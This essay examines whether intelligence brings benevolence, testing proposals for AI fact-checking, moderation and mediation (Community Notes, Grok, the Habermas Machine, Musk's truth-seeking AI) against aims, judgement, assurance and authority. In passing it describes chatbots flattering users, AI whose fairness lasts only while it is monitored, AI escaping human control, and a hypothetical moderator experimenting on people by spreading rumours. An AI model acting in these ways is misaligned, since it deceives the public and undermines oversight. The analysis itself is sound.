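# Does intelligence bring benevolence or good judgement? The benevolent-dictator assumption in proposals for AI to moderate public debate

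## The assumption and its four steps

Some people propose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should check facts in public debate, moderate posts, mediate between people who disagree, or even govern. A common objection is that these proposals make a benevolent-dictator assumption. They take for granted that whoever holds power is well-meaning and competent, leaving only the question of what the power-holder should do. Economists have made the same complaint about policy advice that seems to be written for a benevolent despot. With AI, the assumption usually rests on the idea that a system intelligent enough to sort out people's arguments will also be good and wise.

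In 2026 a right-wing influencer took a screenshot while the Associated Press was updating its California vote counts online. People soon shared the changing numbers as evidence that someone was rigging the Los Angeles mayoral election against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, helped to spread the story. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI programs drafted corrections for Community Notes, the system through which X's users attach context to misleading posts. None of the corrections appeared, because a note goes public only if enough raters with differing views find it fair and accurate (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

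Suppose X dropped the raters and let an AI model decide which claims in such a dispute to mark false. This would be a smaller change than it sounds. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one of their AI programs wrote 52% of the notes that reached the public in June 2026. By September the figure was 55%, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Human raters still vote on whether the program's notes reach the public, and Miller and colleagues call users' control over which notes appear a founding principle.

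There are reasons to remove that vote. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). AI has also become good at fact-checking. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight and finding the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". He was evaluating his own tool, but he has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers and should be able to recognise a bad check.

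The model that replaced the raters would be a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text until it can produce text of its own. They then train it further, for instance on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its output, to make some kinds of response more likely and others less so. Miller and colleagues' program uses one such model, CN Grok, which got extra training on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation.

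### What a defender has to believe

Anyone who defends handing the decision to the model must believe four things. The first is that the model would have good aims, such as an accurate and fair public record (*aims*). The second is that it would decide well in the cases that actually come up (*judgement*). The third is that outsiders could tell that its aims and judgement were good, and that both would stay good (*assurance*). The fourth is that the model should therefore make the decision (*authority*). Any one of these beliefs can be false while the other three are true.

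A model can be skilled and still have bad aims. It could be expert at spotting falsehoods, open to every auditor and backed by a statute, yet check only what the platform owner's opponents say.

Judgement can fail even when nobody means any harm. In June 2026 a Russian attack on Kyiv damaged the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, and a Sydney woman shared the news on Facebook. She then received a notification that an outside fact-checking partner of Meta, Facebook's owner, had found the post false. Other Ukrainians in Australia had the same experience, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026). AI can fail in other ways. DiResta, who built a note-writing bot for the midterms, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had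 already published. She adds that rumours sometimes turn out to be true.

Brazil's electoral court lacked assurance that Meta was treating presidential candidates equally. In October 2026 the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta before the court of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The court gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Prosecutors later told the court that Meta had still not fully complied, including with an order to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). If Meta was right, its system was even-handed but no court could confirm this in the last weeks before the vote.

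Assurance also requires that the moderator stay fair, which is easy to overlook. Miller and colleagues had to freeze their note-writing program's code, settings and models for most of June 2026 to get steady measurements, so their figures describe only that version. A platform that promises a fair moderator is also promising that all later versions will be fair.

Authority differs from the other three claims because no amount of good performance can establish it. A spectator who calls every offside correctly has no authority to stop the match, even if the whole stadium knows the calls are right.

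An author can assume the early steps without arguing for them. Rama, in *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, imagines an AI head of state that has unconstrained power to enforce its decisions, cannot harm people, and pursues the common good as its sole goal. Rama assumes the good intentions in order to study how such a ruler could gain and keep power without violence. This is fair in a thought experiment, but anyone who wants to switch on a real system has to show that these assumptions hold.

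*Benevolence* means caring about the good of others for its own sake. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk by Joshua Fox that distinguished benevolence as a basic aim from benevolence that depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward. The Brazilian court threatened Meta with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day if it failed to treat the candidates equally. A moderator that was fair only because of the fine would have the second kind, and its fairness would end when the court stopped monitoring it.

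*Good judgement*, or practical wisdom, means reliably seeing what matters in a particular case, weighing it well and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. When a new election rumour spreads, for example, it would include noticing that no eyewitness has spoken yet.

*Legitimacy* means having the right to make binding decisions, which is different from making good ones. DiResta uses the word a little differently when she observes that a crowd's correction can have legitimacy with people who distrust professional fact-checkers. She is describing acceptance, which differs from the right to decide because people sometimes go along with a usurper or defy a proper court.

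### Two senses of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This report uses the word in this narrow sense unless otherwise noted. Narrow intelligence covers finding good means to a goal, but not judging the goal. The wide sense adds the ability to reflect on whether goals are worth having. For example, a chess program with only narrow intelligence would try to beat a small child, while an adult may decide that the point of the game is for both players to enjoy it, and so lose on purpose.

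The chess game comes from *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* by Müller and Cannon (2021; Michael Cannon, not Lincoln), who think that a well-known argument uses "intelligence" in both senses. Its first premise is that AI far more intelligent than humans may come and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that such AI threatens humanity's survival. Müller and Cannon reply that the first premise is about intelligence in the wide sense, while the second is true only of intelligence in the narrow sense. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

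Whether or not they are right about that argument, the same slip can run in the optimistic direction:

1. This model is highly intelligent: it beats most people at finding evidence and solving problems.
2. Highly intelligent beings reflect on their goals and give up the bad ones.
3. So this model will have given up its bad goals.

The evidence for the first line shows only narrow intelligence, but the second line has some appeal only if intelligence is meant in the wide sense. If the word keeps one meaning throughout, either the second line loses its support or the first needs different evidence, because a high score on fact-checking does not show that a system questions its own purposes. It is easy to slip between the two senses, since even careful writers use the word loosely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three different conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book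 *Superintelligence*: the ability to do the mental tasks that humans do, a quantity along a single scale, and means-ends skill.

Not everyone accepts that the wide sense of intelligence adds anything. Müller and Cannon illustrate it with a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general never asks whether to fight the war at all. Häggström (2021) makes a similar point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he says he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He argues that an agent reflecting on its goals needs a standard for comparing them, and that the standard it has is its existing goal. On this view, reflection will usually leave an agent's goals unchanged. So the second line of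 the optimistic argument needs defending even if intelligence is understood in the wide sense, because the ability to reflect on goals does not guarantee good ones.

### Three claims about intelligence and good aims

People who say that a smarter AI would be a better one may mean any of three things.

The boldest claim is that any sufficiently intelligent system must have good aims. A single possible counterexample would refute it, and it is directly contradicted by the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) groups Bostrom with David Hume, who held that skill in reasoning about means is compatible with any end. It contrasts them with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that the same skill might lead to real moral insight.

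A more modest claim is that intelligence makes good aims more likely. As *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues, showing that a clever and malign AI could exist does not show that one is probable, so a merely possible counterexample does little to refute this claim. Testing it requires evidence about the systems people actually build. Some arguments for a link between intelligence and good aims also fail to establish benevolence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects any complete separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, intelligence comes with values of some sort, but a wolf has values in this sense too, so they need not be benevolent.

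Even if more capable models behave better, their capability may not be the cause. The developers of the most capable models may also work hardest on how their models behave.

The last claim is that developers can train good aims into a system. Many people who worry about AI accept this claim while rejecting the other two. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three routes from intelligence to better conduct: good behaviour may pay, an agent may acquire lasting benevolent dispositions, or it may come to value human welfare for itself. They judged that none could be relied on in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states, "Beneficial goals will not emerge automatically". Designers should therefore build them in, but whether they can is a practical question. Bostrom notes that a pairing of high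 intelligence with humane goals may be logically possible and still hard to build.

Community Notes gives a small example of the difficulty. Miller and colleagues tune their program to produce as many notes as possible that raters will find helpful, and to delete drafts that are unlikely to pass. In most cases raters may well find accurate notes helpful. But in the Los Angeles case they rejected an accurate correction, and a program tuned perfectly to this goal would presumably have deleted it.

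### Powers over debate

How much a defender has to prove also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Five powers come up repeatedly, and they differ in how easily the people affected can ignore them.

| Power | What the AI does | Can the people affected ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Replies when someone asks whether a claim is true | Yes, if they have other sources |
| Drafting compromises | Writes a text for people who disagree to accept or reject | Yes, as long as they keep the vote |
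| Labelling claims | Attaches a note or warning to a post | Readers can; the post's author cannot |
| Ranking posts | Decides how many people see a post, and how soon | No; readers cannot see what is missing |
| Removing posts | Takes down a post or suspends an account | No |

The mildest option is to let people ask an AI about a post, as X's users do when they type "@grok is this true?" under one. Having an AI draft notes is nearly as mild, because Community Notes raters can reject anything it writes. Researchers have tried this with Supernotes, which merge several proposed notes into one. But raters can approve only what has been drafted, and Miller and colleagues report that 42% of the posts with a published note have notes only from AI.

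A label leaves the post up, and any reader can scroll past it, but it can still reduce how widely the post spreads. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Even if the woman in Sydney disbelieved the notification she received, she could not stop it from reducing her readership.

People may never learn that someone has used this power through ranking. Lula's campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts, which people could not have noticed just by reading their feeds. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo then reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged restrictions on his accounts compared with Bolsonaro's.

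Removal is visible and takes full effect until it is reversed. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta largely blamed its automated systems for that fall's errors. By June, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and that users can appeal. Employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because Meta could make fewer mistakes and still leave some users unable to reach anyone about them.

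## What proposals for AI in public debate assume

The best-known optimists about AI and public debate write about question-answering chatbots, which anyone can ignore, and don't ask for any of the stronger powers in that table. They expect the benefit to build up over millions of separate conversations. The economics blogger Noah Smith, the philosopher Dan Williams, and the journalists Dylan Matthews and John Burn-Murdoch each published a version of this case in early 2026. None of the four argues that the models are good because they are clever. They give different reasons why a chatbot would improve debate, and those reasons fail under different conditions.

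### A pull towards the middle

Smith argues, in an essay that Asia Times republished, that chatbots will move people towards the political middle if they have any persuasive power. A Democrat who talks about politics mostly hears other Democrats, who in turn mostly hear other Democrats. When the two parties do meet online, they tend to shout, which hardens both sides' views. A chatbot is trained on text that both sides wrote, so someone who asks it about politics gets something close to the country's average view instead of their friends'.

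Smith wants this as a counterweight to what he calls the Shouting Class, people who win status online through hostility. He used to hope that the owners of social networks would quieten them by changing their algorithms, but he has given up on that, partly because he doubts that the owners want to. So Smith doesn't assume that a benevolent dictator runs the platform. It is a little odd, then, that his remedy relies on chatbots, which also have owners. Musk, for example, controls both X and Grok, the chatbot that X's users consult.

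He answers that owners find it hard to give a model their politics. He cites a study of fact-checking on X, discussed below, in which Grok was more likely to correct Republican posts than Democratic ones, despite Musk's efforts to make it less "woke". But the study's data end in September 2025, and Musk's lack of success by then doesn't show that an owner cannot succeed.

The step from training text to answers is also less direct than Smith suggests. He says in a note that developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, more for maths and coding than for politics. But Clay Shirky, who oversees AI in education at New York University, said at a 2025 panel that companies tune their models on people's ratings "at incredible scale" (The UnPopulist published the transcript as *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*). That tuning can also shape political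 answers, so a chatbot's opinions match the average of its training text only to the extent that its developers haven't changed them.

Smith acknowledges the biggest limit of his proposal. He expects opinion to gather around a consensus "whether or not the consensus is right", and adds that getting people to agree is a different task from getting them to be correct. The model therefore does not have to care about anyone or be especially wise. But his case depends on readers accepting that a calmer public with some shared mistakes would be better than the present one, which is a political judgement that facts about AI cannot settle.

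### Experts on demand

Williams expects chatbots to return influence from the crowd to experts. He calls language models "a technocratising force", in contrast to social media, which took power from experts and gatekeepers (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

He gives two reasons why a chatbot might succeed where human experts have failed. First, it can answer each person's specific questions. A parent who suspects that vaccines cause autism can raise one doubt after another and get the relevant evidence each time, without wearing out anyone's patience. Second, it is polite. People often feel, sometimes rightly, that an expert who corrects them is being condescending, and a chatbot can give them the same information without insulting them.

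Williams gives a commercial explanation for why a company's chatbot would side with the experts. AI companies hope to make money by selling expert-level help to everybody, and a product that gave partisan or misleading answers would be worth less. Dangerous falsehoods could also bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The shopkeeper in Kant's example reasons the same way when he charges a child the fair price because he would lose customers if he were known for cheating. Like the conditional benevolence described earlier, this motive protects the child only while honesty is profitable.

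Companies also do not always profit from making chatbots honest. Shirky thinks that tuning models to people's preferences would have made them more accurate if people were rational truth-seekers, but that it produced flattery because people like to hear that they are right. When OpenAI launched a less flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, he recalled, users objected so strongly that the company announced within 72 hours that it would bring the old one back. Williams accepts that flattery is a real bias, but argues that chatbots will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. That seems a fair standard for a service people can ignore. It would be a poor one for a system that removes posts, because someone whose true post is removed is not helped by the system being more reliable than other sources.

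Williams also grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Its article compares his idea with that of the American writer Walter Lippmann, who a century ago wanted bureaus of experts to inform the public and naively trusted them to serve the public interest. An AI's patience and good manners don't correct expert bias or error, because they help a wrong answer as much as a right one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions.

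### Everyone gets the same answer

Matthews is more interested in whether a chatbot gives everyone the same views than in whose views it favours. In *Pro-social media*, he divides communication technologies into those that make people's pictures of the world diverge, such as the printing press and social media, and those that make them converge, such as American network television. He thinks language models belong in the second group.

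Matthews's example comes from X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, the investor Paul Graham commented on the shooting, and many conservatives attacked him for it. Some people who replied asked Grok to settle the matter. Grok answered that Good had not tried to run the agent over and that lethal force was not justified. Matthews adds that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give similar answers to the same questions, because their makers train them in similar ways on similar text.

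Matthews acknowledges that convergence is not always good. In the mid-1960s, nine in ten American televisions in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts. In 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later the same opinion was acceptable on air. The networks had given the country a shared picture of events, but that picture was slanted on segregation. Matthews also worries that a chatbot that flatters its users will tell each of them something different, though he suspects that this happens to a minority, after long conversations.

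Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect for the Financial Times. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he took tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society and tested where popular chatbots would lead a conversation on the same questions. He had already used the answers to argue that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post on social media. Grok guided people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. All four pulled people away from the extremes. In a follow-up article, Kotran (2026) calls the exercise a simulation. It may show where chatbots stand in relation to the public, but it cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

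Critics objected to the method. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". The blogger behind From Arse to Elbow, in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), came to think, after discussing the data with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey's questions exaggerated the gap between the two parties' voters, so that the "far left" end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stands. If that is right, some of the supposed extremists whom the chatbots were moderating held views similar to Obama's.

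This criticism doesn't undermine one of Burn-Murdoch's findings, which helps to decide between Smith's and Williams's explanations. Both predict a chatbot that discourages cranks, but they conflict wherever most experts disagree with much of the public. In those cases, Smith's explanation implies that a chatbot should give something like the public's average view, while Williams's implies that it should give the experts' view. Burn-Murdoch found that conspiracy beliefs about rigged elections, or about vaccines and autism, are more common among people who post on social media than among the public as a whole. He also found that chatbots almost never agree with these beliefs, whereas a chatbot that gave the public's average view would agree some of the time.

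So on these questions Williams looks closer to the truth, and the training text alone doesn't explain the chatbots' answers. Something else favours expert sources, perhaps the developers' choice of data, their further training of the model, or the model's own skill at telling good evidence from bad. Smith's picture was attractive because it didn't depend on anyone making wise decisions. But if the chatbots side with experts because of developers' choices, the result does depend on people's decisions, and developers could choose differently next year.

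### How reliable the answers are

People had been using chatbots in this way for about a year before the four essays appeared. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI tool, between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

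Renault and his co-authors also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, rather than through X, did about as well as the humans. A September 2026 revision of the study covers slightly fewer requests but has a larger comparison with fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026) report the new figures in *Fact-check?*. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

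On those figures, a model from early 2025 disagreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they disagreed with each other. That is encouraging for anyone who wants cheap fact-checks, but it does not show that the model was right about the four posts in ten on which the professionals split. Those are presumably the posts that most need good judgement.

People and bots disagree partly because they are answering different questions. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of published notes on posts Grok had judged true did not dispute the main claim, but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or some lesser detail. For example, a photograph of a real flood can mislead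 if last year's date has been cropped out. Deciding whether to tell the reader that the photograph is real or that the post is misleading takes judgement, which a true-or-false verdict leaves out.

Wack and Warren's own, more recent data cover 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. They also had Perplexity assess a sample. Among the claims Perplexity could resolve, its verdict matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are not comparable with the 52.6% in the earlier study, which also counted mixed verdicts. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. When a post eventually got a published Community Note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

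For assurance, it matters more how often people can check Grok's answers. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Without a named source or link, readers have to take Grok's reliability on trust.

Whether people extend that trust depends on whose chatbot it is. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his colleagues found that reading an AI fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants responded along party lines when they knew the check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The people who ask Grok for checks are much more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Matthews's television comparison assumed a few channels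 with much the same news. If each party adopts its own chatbot, similar answers may not give people a shared picture of the facts, because they will discount the other party's chatbot.

### How an AI mediator works

Other proposals use AI to help people who disagree find something they can all sign. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

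1. The members of a small group each write down, in private, what they think about a question such as whether voting should be compulsory.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model, which the researchers trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the members had held an election, and picks a winner.
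5. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the system picks a winner in the same way.
7. The members say whether they prefer the result to the alternatives.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time in the head-to-head comparison, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views tended to move closer together during the process. The successful statements incorporated criticism from the minority while respecting the majority's position.

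None of the seven steps depends on the system being kind. Its makers trained it to seek statements that people will endorse, and the people say at the end whether it found one. A member who thinks a draft is evasive can write that down in step 5. The system needs some good judgement to write the drafts, but a bad draft wastes only the group's time.

A weakness of this method is that people also endorse statements for bad reasons. The machine did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have approved a statement containing it. Vague statements also win votes, and Shirky warned that AI tools for groups might learn to write language that "papers over" disagreement, because a company that wants contented customers gains more when a group feels good than when it thinks clearly.

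Related tools serve groups too large for everyone to read everyone else's contributions. Puja Ohlhaver, a Harvard researcher who spoke on the same panel as Shirky, described Talk to the City, which collected people's contributions over WhatsApp during an election for governor of Tokyo. The AI sorted the contributions into clusters and helped find statements that bridged them, so that candidates could see where voters agreed and disagreed. Engaged California used similar methods after the state's wildfires. Ohlhaver said that a user of these tools can highlight either conflict or consensus. She meant this as a virtue, and it may be one, but someone has to choose which to highlight. People who gave the Habermas Machine their opinions also judged its output, whereas a citizen of Tokyo who sent a WhatsApp message had no comparable way to reject the summary and would have had to trust whoever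 ran the tool.

### Notes that people still have to approve

Community Notes now uses the same method every day, drafting text and predicting whether people will approve it. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains the safeguard, which is that people rate AI-written notes the same way they rate everyone else's.

Those ratings are not a simple majority vote. In 2022 the developers of the system published its core model, which predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

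$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater usually is. The product $f_u f_n$ represents agreement in viewpoint, and is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for everything else, and a note needs a high $i_n$ to appear.

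Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and raters on the left have $f_u = 1$ while those on the right have $f_u = -1$. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, the model fits this with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.1$, which attributes the support to viewpoint. If both sides rate another note 0.9, then $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.5$, so that note scores far higher. The formula has no term for truth, so an accurate note that one side dislikes will fail, as the corrections in the Los Angeles case did.

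AI drafts have done reasonably well under this system. The Columbia Journalism Review found that raters judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as human ones, although some bots did much better than others. Its reporters also found many AI notes that were wrong or missed crucial context. AI's share of all helpful notes has grown quickly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put it at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. By September, as noted earlier, a single program was writing more than half.

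The safeguard depends on having enough raters, and AI may be reducing their number. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok arrived on X to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that estimate. Volunteers who can get an answer from Grok in a minute have less reason to spend an evening rating notes. If this continues, hardly anyone could be left to decide on what AI proposes, even if X never announces a change.

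Raters don't control everything, because X has coded Community Notes to show the public only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "Helpful", against 50.0% for critical notes. None of the defending notes appeared. X says in its documentation that it plans to allow such notes eventually. Until it does, Community Notes won't help readers who wrongly doubt a true post, however well the notes are drafted or however fairly they are rated. The restriction may have been sensible when X chose it, since raters had complained that many such notes were unnecessary. But it shows that a company can leave every decision in a system to the public and still control which options the public has.

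The two systems also cover different posts. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample carried a published note. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those that get notes. They also found that Grok's answers often reach only a small audience. So for most of the posts that people question, they get Grok's answer without the safeguard of raters' approval.

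### What the public wants

People clearly want answers from AI. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. The evidence on whether people want AI to moderate debate is older and more limited. In late 2021, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about social media companies using computer programs to find false information on their sites. Of those asked, 38% thought this had been a good idea for society, 31% thought it had been a bad one, and 30% were unsure. ChatGPT appeared a year later, so the respondents were judging much cruder programs.

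In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 100 American Facebook users to judge moderation decisions by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. The participants found the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Surveys on the subject are therefore hard to interpret, because someone who says AI moderators would be fair may be imagining a moderator that agrees with them.

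In a more recent survey on a narrower question, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok rates claims as true when people ask it to check them. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, which is about right. People seem to understand that a checker will confirm some of the claims they doubt, which professional fact-checkers and Community Notes rarely do. The finding supports a service that answers questions, but not letting that service take posts down.

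### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Elon Musk expects a trait of the AI itself to make it treat people well, rather than relying on text, incentives or votes. In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe". He said that humans, similarly, could hunt down all chimpanzees, but are glad that they exist and try to protect their habitats.

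The argument needs three claims:

1. The AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Humanity is among the more interesting things in the universe.
3. An agent protects what it finds interesting.

The first claim is about the AI's goal, which Musk proposes to instil through training, so he is not saying that intelligence alone makes an AI safe. Even if the training works and the second claim is true, the third claim remains a problem.

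Being interested in something is different from wanting what is good for it. Entomologists find beetles fascinating, and collect them by killing them and pinning them to a board. Chimpanzees are an awkward example for Musk, because scientists long kept them in laboratories and infected them with human diseases precisely because they are so interesting and so like us. The people who got chimpanzees out of the laboratories mostly acted out of concern for them.

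Even an agent that wanted to preserve us for study would not need many of us. A few thousand people, or very detailed records, might be enough. It might also learn more by experimenting on us than by watching us. An AI moderator with this motive could reasonably let a rumour spread in one city and suppress it in another to see what happened. Its interest might fade once it had learned what it wanted. In Fox's terms, this benevolence depends on what the other party has to offer, which here is our novelty rather than our power to punish.

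A love of truth would not by itself make an AI honest, though Musk's defenders could argue that it would, and honesty would be valuable in a fact-checker. Wanting to know the truth is different from wanting to tell it. A spy, for example, wants to know the truth very badly and lies to get it. Developers would have to train an AI for honesty separately.

Musk could defend the more modest claim that truth-seeking helps with the second of the four steps. A system that tries to get things right will tend to look for evidence against its first answer and notice when a source is weak, and these habits are part of good judgement. But truth-seeking doesn't help with the first step, because a system can understand exactly what a policy would do to people and be indifferent to it. To close this gap, Musk would have to add a fourth claim, that the AI also cares about how people fare. His argument would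 then no longer need the claim that the AI finds people interesting.

### How far the charge holds

Most advocates of AI in public debate do not confuse intelligence with goodness. Smith relies instead on training text, Williams on commercial incentives, and the designers of AI mediators and note-writers on people's votes. Smith and Williams both admit that their chatbots could lead the public into error. Musk comes closest to confusing the two, but even he starts from an aim that somebody would have to train into the AI.

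But several of these proposals still assume a benevolent dictator, with the company that runs the machine in that role instead of the machine itself. From Arse to Elbow makes a version of this point about the word "moderate", which comes from the Latin for "controlled". The blogger argues that centrist commentators like AI because it would keep debate within limits set by its owners, and adds that some fringe opinions will turn out to be right and that chatbots which reflect today's expert opinion will share its mistakes. Roper similarly worries that AI companies are replacing media owners as gatekeepers and are less interested than most newspapers in challenging the powerful.

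The point behind the wordplay is better than the wordplay itself, since the origin of a word proves nothing about chatbots and a model doesn't control anyone just by declining to endorse a myth about vaccines. A chatbot's answers may fall in the middle of public opinion because the evidence supports them or because its owner wants them there. The two kinds of chatbot could give identical answers on any given day, but they would diverge when the evidence or the owner's interests changed. Howard K. Smith's viewers in 1961 were watching moderate television, and could not have told from the broadcasts which kind of moderation they were getting.

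This is why assurance is an issue for every proposal in the table below, including those that don't rely on the AI's goodwill. An AI that rules on posts without raters, the option described at the start of this report, needs the most assurance because it lacks the votes that let the other designs work without proof that the AI has good aims.

| Proposal | What should keep it good | Aims | Judgement | Assurance | Authority |
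|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: chatbots pull opinion to the middle | Text from all sides | Not needed | Little | Owners will not tilt it | Not needed |
| Williams: experts on demand | Profit and legal risk | Not needed while honesty pays | Must find the right experts | Incentives will last | Not needed |
| Matthews and Burn-Murdoch: a converging medium | Similar training, same answers for all | Not needed | Must converge on the truth | Answers will not drift apart by user or party | Not needed |
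| AI mediator | Members' votes | Not needed while members can refuse | Some, in drafting | Operator reports views fairly | Stays with members |
| AI-written notes | Human ratings | Not needed while enough people rate | Some, in drafting | Raters stay; X's rules are fair | Stays with raters and X |
| AI that labels or removes posts alone | Its developer's training | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
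| Musk: truth-seeking AI | Curiosity about humanity | Needed; curiosity does not supply them | Curiosity helps | Needed | Needed if it is to decide for others |

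## The argument that intelligence and goals are independent

Musk's truth-seeking AI could know exactly what a policy would do to people and still not care. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought this was possible for any mind, because knowing facts is different from wanting things. The modern claim that a machine could be highly intelligent and have almost any goal starts from his argument, which is nearly three centuries old.

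### Hume on reason and ends

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that people use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and to find out what causes what. He thought neither could move anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the arithmetic does not make him want to pay it. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. Passions, Hume's broad word for desires, aversions and emotions, move people to act. Reason only directs those passions, which is why he wrote that it "ought only to be the slave of the passions".

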